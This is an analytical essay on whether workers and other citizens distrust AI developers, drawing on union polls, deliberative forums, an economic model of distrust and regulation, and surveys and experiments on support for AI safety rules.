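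Working Families Power, a group that partners with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a much larger poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. The New Republic reported that the pollsters defined class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and financial security, which is more careful than the usual method of counting everyone without a degree as working class. Of those polled, 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States. That is close to the 70% of all adults in Quinnipiac's poll who expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The questions differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no reason to think that the working class is unusually worried.

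### Union members

The best-known figure on unions and trust in AI comes from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Its *New Polling*, from May 2026, reported that unions were the only institution with positive net trust, at +26, and that people trusted them more than either party or employers to protect workers from AI harms. David Binder Research conducted the poll. According to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, the sample was 1,164 registered voters, with extra interviews to bring the number of union members to 364. Unions' ratings were 38% positive and 12% negative, with the other half of voters giving neither answer. Positive ratings were 17% for the Democratic Party, 10% for the Republican Party and 6% for employers.

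This result measures how voters see unions, not how union members see AI developers. The AFL-CIO also had an interest in finding it, because the poll tested the federation's own AI program. Six months before the midterm elections, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, called the results "a mandate to deliver" that program.

The claim that only unions have positive net trust also depends on which institutions the pollster asked about. When Gallup (2026) asked about confidence in institutions generally, 67% of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, 26% in organized labor, 20% in technology companies and 17% in big business. Unions led technology companies by only six points. The two polls are compatible, since voters may well have modest confidence in unions overall and still prefer them to the alternatives for protecting workers from AI.

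In a survey of workers that the AFL-CIO released for Labor Day, 61% of those aged 18 to 30 trusted unions, compared with 52% of all workers (*Shuler*, The STAND, 2026). In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses' use of AI has fallen most among young adults. A union campaign against AI developers would therefore probably find its most receptive audience among young workers, many of whom do not belong to a union.

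The Binder poll included 364 union members, enough to estimate their distrust of AI developers to within about 5 points, or a little more after weighting. The AFL-CIO's release reports that union households see AI as an issue of privacy and freedom about equally, but gives no figure for their trust in developers. Another union page, The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, describes voters as trusting labor far more than "Silicon Valley billionaires" but gives no percentages for either.

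### Employers and developers

Some of the complaints that the AFL-CIO collected are about employers rather than developers. One union member in a focus group complained that "an algorithm can't be held accountable for unfair labor practices", and that companies could therefore blame the AI for their decisions. This complaint about managers avoiding responsibility would be just as valid if the algorithm were a simple spreadsheet formula.

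The AFL-CIO's figures on monitoring are also about employers. Only 7% of working respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, while 70% said it had not. Some of the 70% presumably work for employers that have no such monitoring to disclose. The remedy for secret monitoring is a workplace AI rule.

Trust in managers also affects what workers get out of the same technology. Makridis found that frequent AI users who trusted their organization's leaders reported productivity gains that were larger by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), a substantial difference. Of two accountants using the same model, one might see it as a help and the other as a threat because of what they expect their managers to do with the time it saves.

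In a Morning Consult poll, people trusted employers slightly more than AI companies to use AI responsibly. But when the Binder poll asked who would protect workers from AI, only 6% rated employers positively. People seem to expect their employer to use AI about as responsibly as most institutions would, but not to protect them if AI threatens their jobs.

### The missing comparison

None of these surveys reports trust in AI developers by occupation or union membership. One reason is that only about 9% of adults belonged to a union in Gallup's August 2026 survey. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would therefore include about 90 union members, and the margin of error for that group would be at least 10 points. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025), a Harvard study of union politics, avoided this problem by surveying 3,000 workers, half of them union members. Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, which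 asked about confidence in companies that develop and use AI, probably included more than 400 union members, enough for a useful estimate if Pew recorded union membership.

Researchers may already have some of the necessary data. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, recorded both people's position in the labor force and their trust in technology firms. It used them as separate explanations of support for regulation and did not examine whether the two were related.

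Distrust of AI companies is not confined to workers. Pew found that 59% of adults distrusted the companies, and blue-collar workers make up only about 21% of adults, according to Quinnipiac's figures. Even if every blue-collar worker distrusted the companies, about 48% of other adults would have to distrust them too. Union members are a smaller group still, so if 80% of them distrusted the companies, 57% of other adults would as well.

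The data therefore suggest that distrust is broad. People with less education are less likely than graduates to say that AI's leaders fail to represent them, so the data do not support the claim that distrust is concentrated among less educated people. It is unknown whether manual workers or union members distrust AI developers more than other adults do. No published survey described here would have detected a ten-point difference in either direction for either group.

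## What people conclude about AI companies after deliberation

Quinnipiac found that nearly half of American adults do not know enough to judge whether AI's leaders represent their interests. In a deliberative forum, organizers give such people balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask for their views again. Comparing the answers could show whether distrust of AI companies grows or fades as people learn more. But organizers have mostly asked how AI products should behave, and have rarely measured trust in the companies before and after the discussion.

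### How a forum works

The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence users' views, the poll is meant to show what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this format for a forum on chatbots that it ran with Meta in October 2023. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and roughly a third were interested in taking part. The organizers invited most of these people and assigned the rest to a control group that would only answer the surveys. The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 people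 in the control group completed both surveys.

Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend, they met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a joint session. Everyone then took the survey again.

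Surveying the same people before and after a deliberative forum can show which opinions change when people hear the arguments against them, which an ordinary poll cannot do. A control group helps rule out other causes, such as a news story that week. Analysts subtract the average change among controls from the average change among participants. If participants' support for a proposal rises by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale and the controls' support rises by 0.3, the estimated effect of the forum is 0.5 points.

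This comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In the United States, 41% of the people invited to Meta's forum took part, while 61% of the control group completed the second survey. People who agree to spend a weekend at a forum may differ from those who agree to complete a survey. Chang and colleagues compared the groups' opinions before the forum and found a significant difference on only one proposal in the United States but on 13 of 36 in Germany, so the German results need the most caution.

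### Warmer towards AI, stricter about data

After Meta's forum, participants had a better opinion of AI but were less willing to let companies use people's data without telling them.

| Meta's forum, October 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact: before | 77.6% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 49.8% |
| AI has a positive impact: after | 81.7% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
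| Effect on support for chatbots using past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Effect on support for the same use if the user is informed and can delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

The last two rows show the forum's effect compared with the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Only four of the 36 effects in the United States were significant, and about two would be expected by chance even if the forum had changed nothing. The results on data are more convincing because they are in the same direction in all four countries.

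It is less clear why people became more positive about AI, because Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on the proposals but not on this question. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time around the event, and some may have become more positive because they liked it. In the United States, the share who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. But Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found a similar change in a deliberative poll on the use of AI in refugee placement, welfare and parole. According to the abstract on the *Science and Technology* page of CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, participants became more supportive after learning about the specific uses, and the experiment had a control group.

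None of this shows that trust in AI companies rose, because the proposals were all about what chatbots should do and what users should be allowed to do with them. Participants could say that a chatbot should cite its sources, but the agenda did not include who should make Meta comply. When the organizers invited messages to technology companies, participants asked for privacy, data security and openness about how companies use data. They also raised job displacement, which was not among the proposals.

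Chang and colleagues break the results down by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by occupation. They report gaps of about 20 points between Americans with only a primary education and everyone else, but this is weak evidence because the primary-education group had about 11 people, 2.8% of the 393 participants.

### When companies choose the questions

Meta initiated the 2023 forum and chose the four countries. According to Democracy Technologies, a site that covers digital participation, this was the first time a private company had initiated a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products. Stanford ran the event, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Participants turned against the use of personal data without notice, even though the sponsor depends on advertising revenue.

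The sponsor's choice of subject matters more, because a company that asks how humanlike its chatbot should be won't learn whether people want the government to test it. Meta's next forum, in October 2024, had nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discuss how AI agents should personalize their services (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025). A later one asked 550 people in the United States and India about privacy and AI-powered wearable devices, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

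Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. The lab held it with a wider group of sponsors than before: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also supplied experts.

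Participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if they had privacy safeguards and could approve an action before the agent completed it. Requiring approval leaves enforcement to the user and does not address the severe harms that frontier safety rules cover.

Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives before-and-after figures, a measure of trust in the companies or a breakdown by occupation. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says, under the heading "Building Trust", that the discussions showed the importance of transparency and education. These would help if people distrust the companies because they misunderstand the technology, but someone who doubts the companies' goodwill has no reason to trust them more after learning how agents work.

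Companies are also free to ignore what participants tell them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore recalls that Anthropic helped gather principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. But in January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with advice from a few outside experts. Landemore also advised OpenAI's 2023 program on public input, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

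### When citizens choose the issues

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI and chose the main issues themselves. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly and paid for it together with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly matched the population in age, sex, education and political views.

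In a survey before the assembly, 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly, and 50% had little or none, a net trust of −40. Swiss public authorities scored +26, and universities +48. After the four days, 39 participants completed an exit survey, and on average they reported a more favorable view of AI. The assembly's report gives no second figure for trust in companies, so it is unknown whether the favorable view extended to them. There was also no control group to show whether opinion was changing outside the assembly as well.

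The 40 participants wanted the state to do much of the supervision. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, and legislation with an independent audit body to check compliance with ethical criteria. They would also impose a tax or levy on "providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". This preference may not hold in the United States, where people have even less confidence in the government than in AI companies.

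In the survey, respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all choices, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%. The assembly made work one of its five issues. None of the five was about dangerous AI, though one proposal dealt with cybercrime and the preamble called for limits on AI's capacity for autonomous decisions. This is some evidence that discussion leads people towards job protection instead of frontier safety rules. But only 40 of the 734 respondents took part in the assembly, and nobody recorded how those 40 ranked the same priorities at the end.

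The choice of experts may also explain the result. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening presentation, which covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives, and he spoke again on the second day. The assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they didn't feel pushed. But the rating couldn't cover arguments they never heard, and a session with a specialist in loss of control might have led to different proposals.

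Work also came first in the Belgian citizens' panel of 2024. *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, lists nine key messages. The first is that AI should help people at work without replacing them, and the third concerns the economic system and relations of power. People in both panels raised the subject of work when no company had chosen the questions, though two panels are too few to establish a pattern.

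### Small forums and big changes

The forum closest to an actual American law took place in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford lab, describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The agenda included AI in the workplace and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and deploy AI. The Act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as whom to hire, but not generative AI, so the forum provides only indirect evidence about trust and frontier safety regulation.

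This forum had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. If the samples were random, comparing participants with controls after the event would have a margin of error of about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Measuring each person's change reduces the margin, because people's earlier answers account for much of the variation. Even so, the 52 Colorado participants are too few to break down into union members and others.

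A high rate of opinion change can also mislead. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. That figure includes changes in either direction. If half of these participants became more favorable to disclosure and half less, the group's overall support would not have changed.

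### Participants and voters

People who take part in a forum about AI may like AI more than those who don't. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when they learned that it would use AI, while those with positive attitudes to AI were more willing. Stanford's platform uses AI to help moderate discussions, so some of the most distrustful invitees may decline if they know this. The control group in Meta's forum could not reveal such a bias, because its members had also expressed interest.

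Politicians answer to voters who have not spent a weekend studying briefing materials. A forum might show that support for outside audits survives the best arguments against them, which would help a legislator judge how well her position would hold up in a campaign. But a campaign does not give both sides equal time, and most voters will hear about an audit bill only from an advertisement, if at all. Two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Hoover Institution held with the Stanford lab and Pepperdine University in December 2025. The findings therefore have an audience in Congress, but the symposium does not put pressure on anyone who ignores them.

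A public mandate would make the results harder to ignore. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael (2026), the party of the committee's vice chair. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose an assembly on how fast frontier AI should develop, independent of both the companies and national governments. They argue that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly might not reassure one either, since a government that distrusts foreign inspectors may also distrust the people who choose the assembly's experts.

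### A forum of workers on frontier safety rules

A forum could test whether workers' distrust of AI developers leads them to support frontier safety rules, but only if it measured trust separately from opinions of AI. Before and after the discussions, workers would rate AI developers, then their own employer and the government, on competence, goodwill and honesty.

The agenda would have to include testing, incident reporting and outside audits of frontier models, alongside limits on automated dismissal and rules for data centers. Participants would also have to rank these, for example by choosing two bills for their union to lobby for this year. They should say who ought to enforce each rule, and whether they would change their vote or give up an evening to support it. A survey six months later would show whether their answers lasted once they were back at work.

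The organizers would need to recruit from occupations that AI affects heavily and those it barely affects, with enough electricians and other building trades workers to compare with office staff. Randomly assigning people to the forum or the control group only after they agree to attend would reduce the problem of unequal turnout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect among union members, the organizers would need about 390 participants and 390 controls, and as many again among other workers. That is about 1,570 people, fewer than the 2,653 who completed Meta's forum and its control surveys. Neither a developer nor a union should choose the experts alone, since each has an interest in which of the rules prevails.

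## Whether distrust of companies creates demand for regulation

Not everyone who distrusts AI companies wants the government to constrain them. Economists have a theory of how distrust creates demand for regulation, and surveys about AI support parts of it.

### A model of distrust and regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people who live under corrupt governments often want those governments to do more. It uses a mathematical model of a society in which each person is either civic or uncivic, roughly honest or dishonest.

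Families first decide whether to raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Each child can later start a business, which earns between 0 and 1. A civic owner's business harms nobody, but an uncivic owner's business harms everyone else, for example by polluting. This harm, *e*, is greater than the most a business can earn.

People then vote on whether to regulate, which in the model means that nobody may open a business without an official's permission. The officials come from the same population, so a society with more uncivic people has more uncivic officials. Officials cannot tell which applicants are civic, so a civic official refuses everyone. An uncivic official sells permission for a bribe. The most profitable bribe is ½, because a higher one would drive away too many applicants. Civic owners refuse to pay, so the only businesses that open belong to uncivic owners who expect to earn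 more than ½ and meet an uncivic official.

Let α be the share of people who are civic. Apart from a very small bonus that the model gives honest owners, the total value of business to society is:

- without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(¾ − *e*)

Suppose *e* is 1.5. If everyone is civic, business is worth 0.5 without regulation and nothing with it, so people vote against regulation. If nobody is civic, business is worth −1 without regulation and −0.375 with it, even though every official takes bribes, because the bribe keeps out the less profitable half of businesses and so prevents half of the harm. People vote for regulation once more than about 37% of the population is uncivic.

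Voters can therefore rationally want regulation from officials they know to be corrupt. According to Aghion and colleagues, these voters think business is even worse than government.

In the model, regulation also affects trust. Parents who expect a regulated, corrupt society do better to raise uncivic children, who can collect bribes. A society can therefore end up with no regulation and universal honesty, or with heavy regulation and universal dishonesty. This contradicts the hope of California's legislators that a safety law would build trust, although a disclosure law like SB 53 gives officials few permissions that they could sell for bribes.

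### Evidence from other industries

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who said one can't be too careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of procedures needed to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation. Distrust and regulation were both low in Nordic and English-speaking countries and tended to be high in Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries. Distrust of major companies was also associated with heavier regulation. But the relationship disappeared among poor countries, partly because some formerly communist ones had high distrust and light regulation.

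Individuals' answers are better evidence than comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways. Within the same country, people with no confidence at all in major companies were more likely to want the government to take responsibility for providing for people, but the difference was only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Having no confidence in civil servants made almost no difference. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 7.8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted the government were also more likely to say so, by 3.2 points, which fits the model's most surprising prediction.

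The effects are small, and a planned economy is very different from a safety test. Aghion and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, not as proof of it. Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, also argues that causation runs in this direction, with concern about market failures leading people to demand intervention. He finds that heavily regulated countries no longer have worse economic outcomes once he accounts for trust.

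The argument for tolerating corrupt officials is also weaker for frontier AI. In the model, bribes keep out the least profitable businesses, which do as much harm as any others. The companies that train frontier models are among the richest, so an agency swayed by money or lobbying would restrain small developers but not those whose models carry the greatest risk.

### When distrust is not enough

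The model assumes that businesses can do serious harm and that even bad officials prevent some of it. A voter thinking about AI may not believe either. Suppose she thinks a company would cause harm *r* if it misbehaved, and that without regulation it would behave well with probability *f*. She then expects harm of *r*(1 − *f*). If a regulator would prevent the harm with probability *g*, a rule is worth *r*(1 − *f*)*g* to her. She should support it if this exceeds the rule's downsides, *c*, which might include slower medical research or higher prices.

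The numbers below are only illustrative, and the cost of the rule is always 10.

| Voter | *r* | *f* | *g* | Value of the rule | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the company, sees high risk | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Distrusts the company, sees high risk | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| Distrusts the company, sees low risk | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Distrusts both company and regulator, sees high risk | 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | No |

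Distrust of the company moves the first voter from opposing the rule to supporting it, but a voter who sees little risk would still oppose it. Even if she were certain that the company would misbehave (*f* = 0), the rule would be worth only 5 to her. For the voter who distrusts the regulator, the same certainty would raise the rule's value to 10, just enough to cover its cost.

Distrust also matters less when the risk seems enormous, because someone who fears a catastrophe can want Anthropic's models tested without thinking badly of Anthropic. If *r* were 1,000, the rule would be worth 50 even to the voter who trusts the company, so she would support it too.

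People do not make this calculation consciously, and the quantities are not independent. Distrust can raise *r*, because someone who suspects a company of cutting corners may come to see its technology as more dangerous. But people who distrust developers for exaggerating what their models can do have less reason to fear the models.

### Trust and perceived risk in the United States

The most direct test for AI is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The study measured trust in AI companies with three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. It estimated how trust was related to support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows how much support changes, in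 standard deviations, when each belief rises by one standard deviation.

| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk included | Bans | Bans, with perceived risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

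People who trusted AI companies less were more supportive of slowing AI down, as the theory predicts. But this association falls by about half after controlling for perceived risk, and disappears for bans. Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous and so lead people to want limits. Or people who fear AI may come to distrust the companies that build it. Surveying people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

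The result for government fits the decision rule well, because two of the three questions behind it were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is close to *g*. But people with more general trust in governments were less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also tended to trust the companies (a correlation of 0.68). A campaign for frontier safety rules may therefore gain more from showing that regulators can regulate AI effectively than from raising general trust in government.

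Bullock and colleagues added the effects of trust and risk, whereas the decision rule multiplies them. Their results therefore do not show whether distrust has more influence on people who see AI as dangerous.

### A seven-country study with a different answer

Trust in companies did not have the predicted effect in a much larger study. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

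The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure each feature's effect. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they would promote people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

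Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it promoted safety instead of innovation. Having governments develop the rules added only about 3 points, as did making the rules international. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.28. With other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI mainly as a risk rated their agreement 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI rated their agreement 0.26 points higher than the rest. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and occupation had no significant effect.

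In the supplementary tables, people with high trust in firms scored 0.13 points *higher* on agreement that AI requires regulation than people with low trust, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. A second model predicts only whether someone agrees at all, meaning a score of 5 or more. In that model, people with high trust had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, which is significant at the 5% level. The asterisks in the table correspond to thresholds of 10%, 5% and 1%, but the note underneath gives 5%, 1% and 0.1%, so a reader who relied on the note would wrongly think that the first result was also significant at the 5% level.

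These coefficients are stronger evidence against the theory than the lack of a significant effect alone, because the confidence interval rules out all but a trivial reduction in support among people with high trust. A small study might have missed a larger effect. There are still several reasons not to conclude that distrust is irrelevant.

Both models control for perceived risk. If distrust increases support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous, controlling for perceived risk removes the effect that the theory predicts. People who trusted technology firms did see less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.37). But even without controls, the correlation between trust and support for regulation was +0.04, so any such effect was too weak to show in the pooled data.

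A ceiling effect also shrinks differences between groups, because when most people already agree, those who feel more strongly have little room to give a higher score. This could hide a negative effect of trust, but it could not produce a positive one. Response habits could make the effect look positive, because some people choose high numbers on any scale and would appear both to trust firms and to favor regulation. About 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions, and the main analysis includes them.

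The most important reason is that the question is so broad. "AI requires regulation" could mean labels on fake videos, privacy rules or a ban on frontier models. The question also mentions no cost, so *c* in the decision rule is close to zero, and even someone who expects companies to behave well most of the time can agree. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI, which would obviously cost the companies something. They also asked about the creators of AI, while the seven-country survey asked about confidence in "technology companies", which include phone makers and online shops. Distrust of AI developers may increase support for restrictive rules without affecting the general belief that AI needs some regulation.

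People with less trust in technology companies more strongly preferred that governments, rather than firms, develop the rules, though even those with more trust slightly preferred governments.

The finding on occupation is also limited, because the models hold education and income constant. Support for regulation was 0.66 points higher among people with high education than among those with low education, and the gap by income was almost as large. The models therefore show that a manual worker and a manager with the same education and income give similar answers, but not that manual workers as a group support regulation as much as managers do.

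In a further exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared elites (people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job) to people who had none of these. The elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and their preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points larger. If legislators think like other elites, they may care less about safety than their voters do. But high incomes were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples, where the preference for safety was weakest overall, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap in safety preference.

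### Wanting rules and wanting stricter rules

Near-universal support for regulation can hide differences between respondents, as a German survey shows. In June 2023, the polling company FORSA telephoned 1,506 people for the government's press office, and 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each answer to the others it directly depends on and attaches probabilities to the links.

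Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements at all, but it was by far the strongest influence on what they thought of the EU's planned rules. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

Even among people who thought the EU's rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who thought them too weak. Only 23% of respondents had already heard of the EU's rules, so most were judging them for the first time. Cremaschi and colleagues did not measure trust in companies, so their study supports the role of perceived risk in the decision rule but provides no evidence about *f*.

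Support for AI rules is also near its ceiling in American surveys. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group focused on American competitiveness in technology, 97% agreed that there should be rules for AI safety and security. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.

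Of the people who wanted to keep the rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. This gap overstates the effect of trust because the second group is tiny. Since 31% of all adults trusted AI, the figures imply that about 77% of people who trusted it wanted to keep the rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. The question was about AI and not its developers, but the four-point difference suggests that most support for safety rules does not depend on distrust.

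### When people distrust both the company and the regulator

Pew found little confidence in either AI companies or the government. In June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that twice as many people chose the government (30%) as Anthropic (14%). Among Republicans, the figures were 38% and 9%. The other 56% of all respondents said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

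When asked about disputes between the government and AI companies in general, 49% of people wanted the government to have the final say, 16% wanted the companies to have it, and 35% were not sure. The preference for government is consistent with people distrusting both but distrusting companies more, so it does not show that they expect the government to handle such disputes well.

A person can support a rule without trusting the government more than the company, because the regulator adds a check on the company rather than replacing it. Under the decision rule, *g* needs to be high enough to justify the cost. If she doubts both the company and the government, she should support the rule only when the possible harm is very large, the rule costs little, or someone she trusts more does the checking.

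Surveys offer some support for outside audits. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Verasight found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Outside audits may therefore suit a distrustful public better than a license from a federal agency. But the public would also have to trust the auditors, which could be difficult if the developers choose and pay them.

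Cost may be a greater obstacle. Harring and Lapuente, who studied environmental policy, found that people with low trust wanted more government regulation but were less willing to pay higher taxes for it. If the same is true of AI, distrustful voters may support a law that requires inspections but oppose funding the inspectors.

So far, many people have supported giving the government more power over AI despite having little confidence in it. In the Verasight survey, 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures hold for the adult population, at least 47% of adults hold both views.

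They may have weighed the two and decided that a poor regulator is better than none, as the voters in the economists' model do. Czeglédi's *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...* (2022) contrasts this interpretation with the nirvana fallacy, the mistake of comparing a flawed reality with an ideal alternative. People who make this mistake see companies' flaws but imagine a perfect regulator, which amounts to setting *g* at 1. Their support would be less secure, because a company that opposed a bill could remind them which officials would enforce it.

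## Whether a threat to one's job creates support for AI rules

People who see AI as risky are more likely to want limits on it, but the risk they have in mind may be unemployment rather than catastrophe. A translator who expects to lose her clients to ChatGPT has a financial reason to want the government to step in, whatever she thinks of OpenAI. She would not necessarily support frontier safety rules, because testing whether models can help make biological weapons would not save her job, and neither would incident reports. A limit on training might save it by delaying models that translate better than she does.

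A worker's job could influence her views on AI rules in three ways. One is self-interest, the wish to protect her own income. Another is what political scientists call sociotropic concern, which is worry about other workers or the whole economy, even if her own job is safe. She may also learn from direct experience, by using a chatbot or having an algorithm assign her tasks. Ordinary surveys have trouble separating these influences, because a programmer who fears for her job probably also uses AI all day and reads about layoffs. Experiments can separate them better because researchers randomly assign the information or experience each participant receives.

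### Threats to one's own job

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave one group news about how technology will affect routine, repetitive jobs, another group news about its effect on white-collar jobs, and a placebo group neither. If self-interest matters, an office worker should respond more to news about office work than to news about assembly lines. On average, the news changed support for regulation only modestly. But people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, in the way self-interest predicts. Perhaps people need to know roughly what AI can do before they recognize that such news applies to their own job. However, the study did not randomly assign knowledge, so education or occupation may explain some of the difference.

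In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, reports that the workers became more favorable to policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not to ordinary redistribution. This summary gives no effect size, so it does not show how much more persuasive a demonstration is than a news story. The workers seem to have wanted to keep their jobs, since people who accept that they will lose their jobs should want better unemployment benefits.

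*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an older experiment with a similar result. Aina Gallego and colleagues told people about the risks of new technology, which raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lose out. In other experiments, Baobao Zhang told people how likely automation was to eliminate jobs, in general or in their own line of work. Participants revised their beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences.

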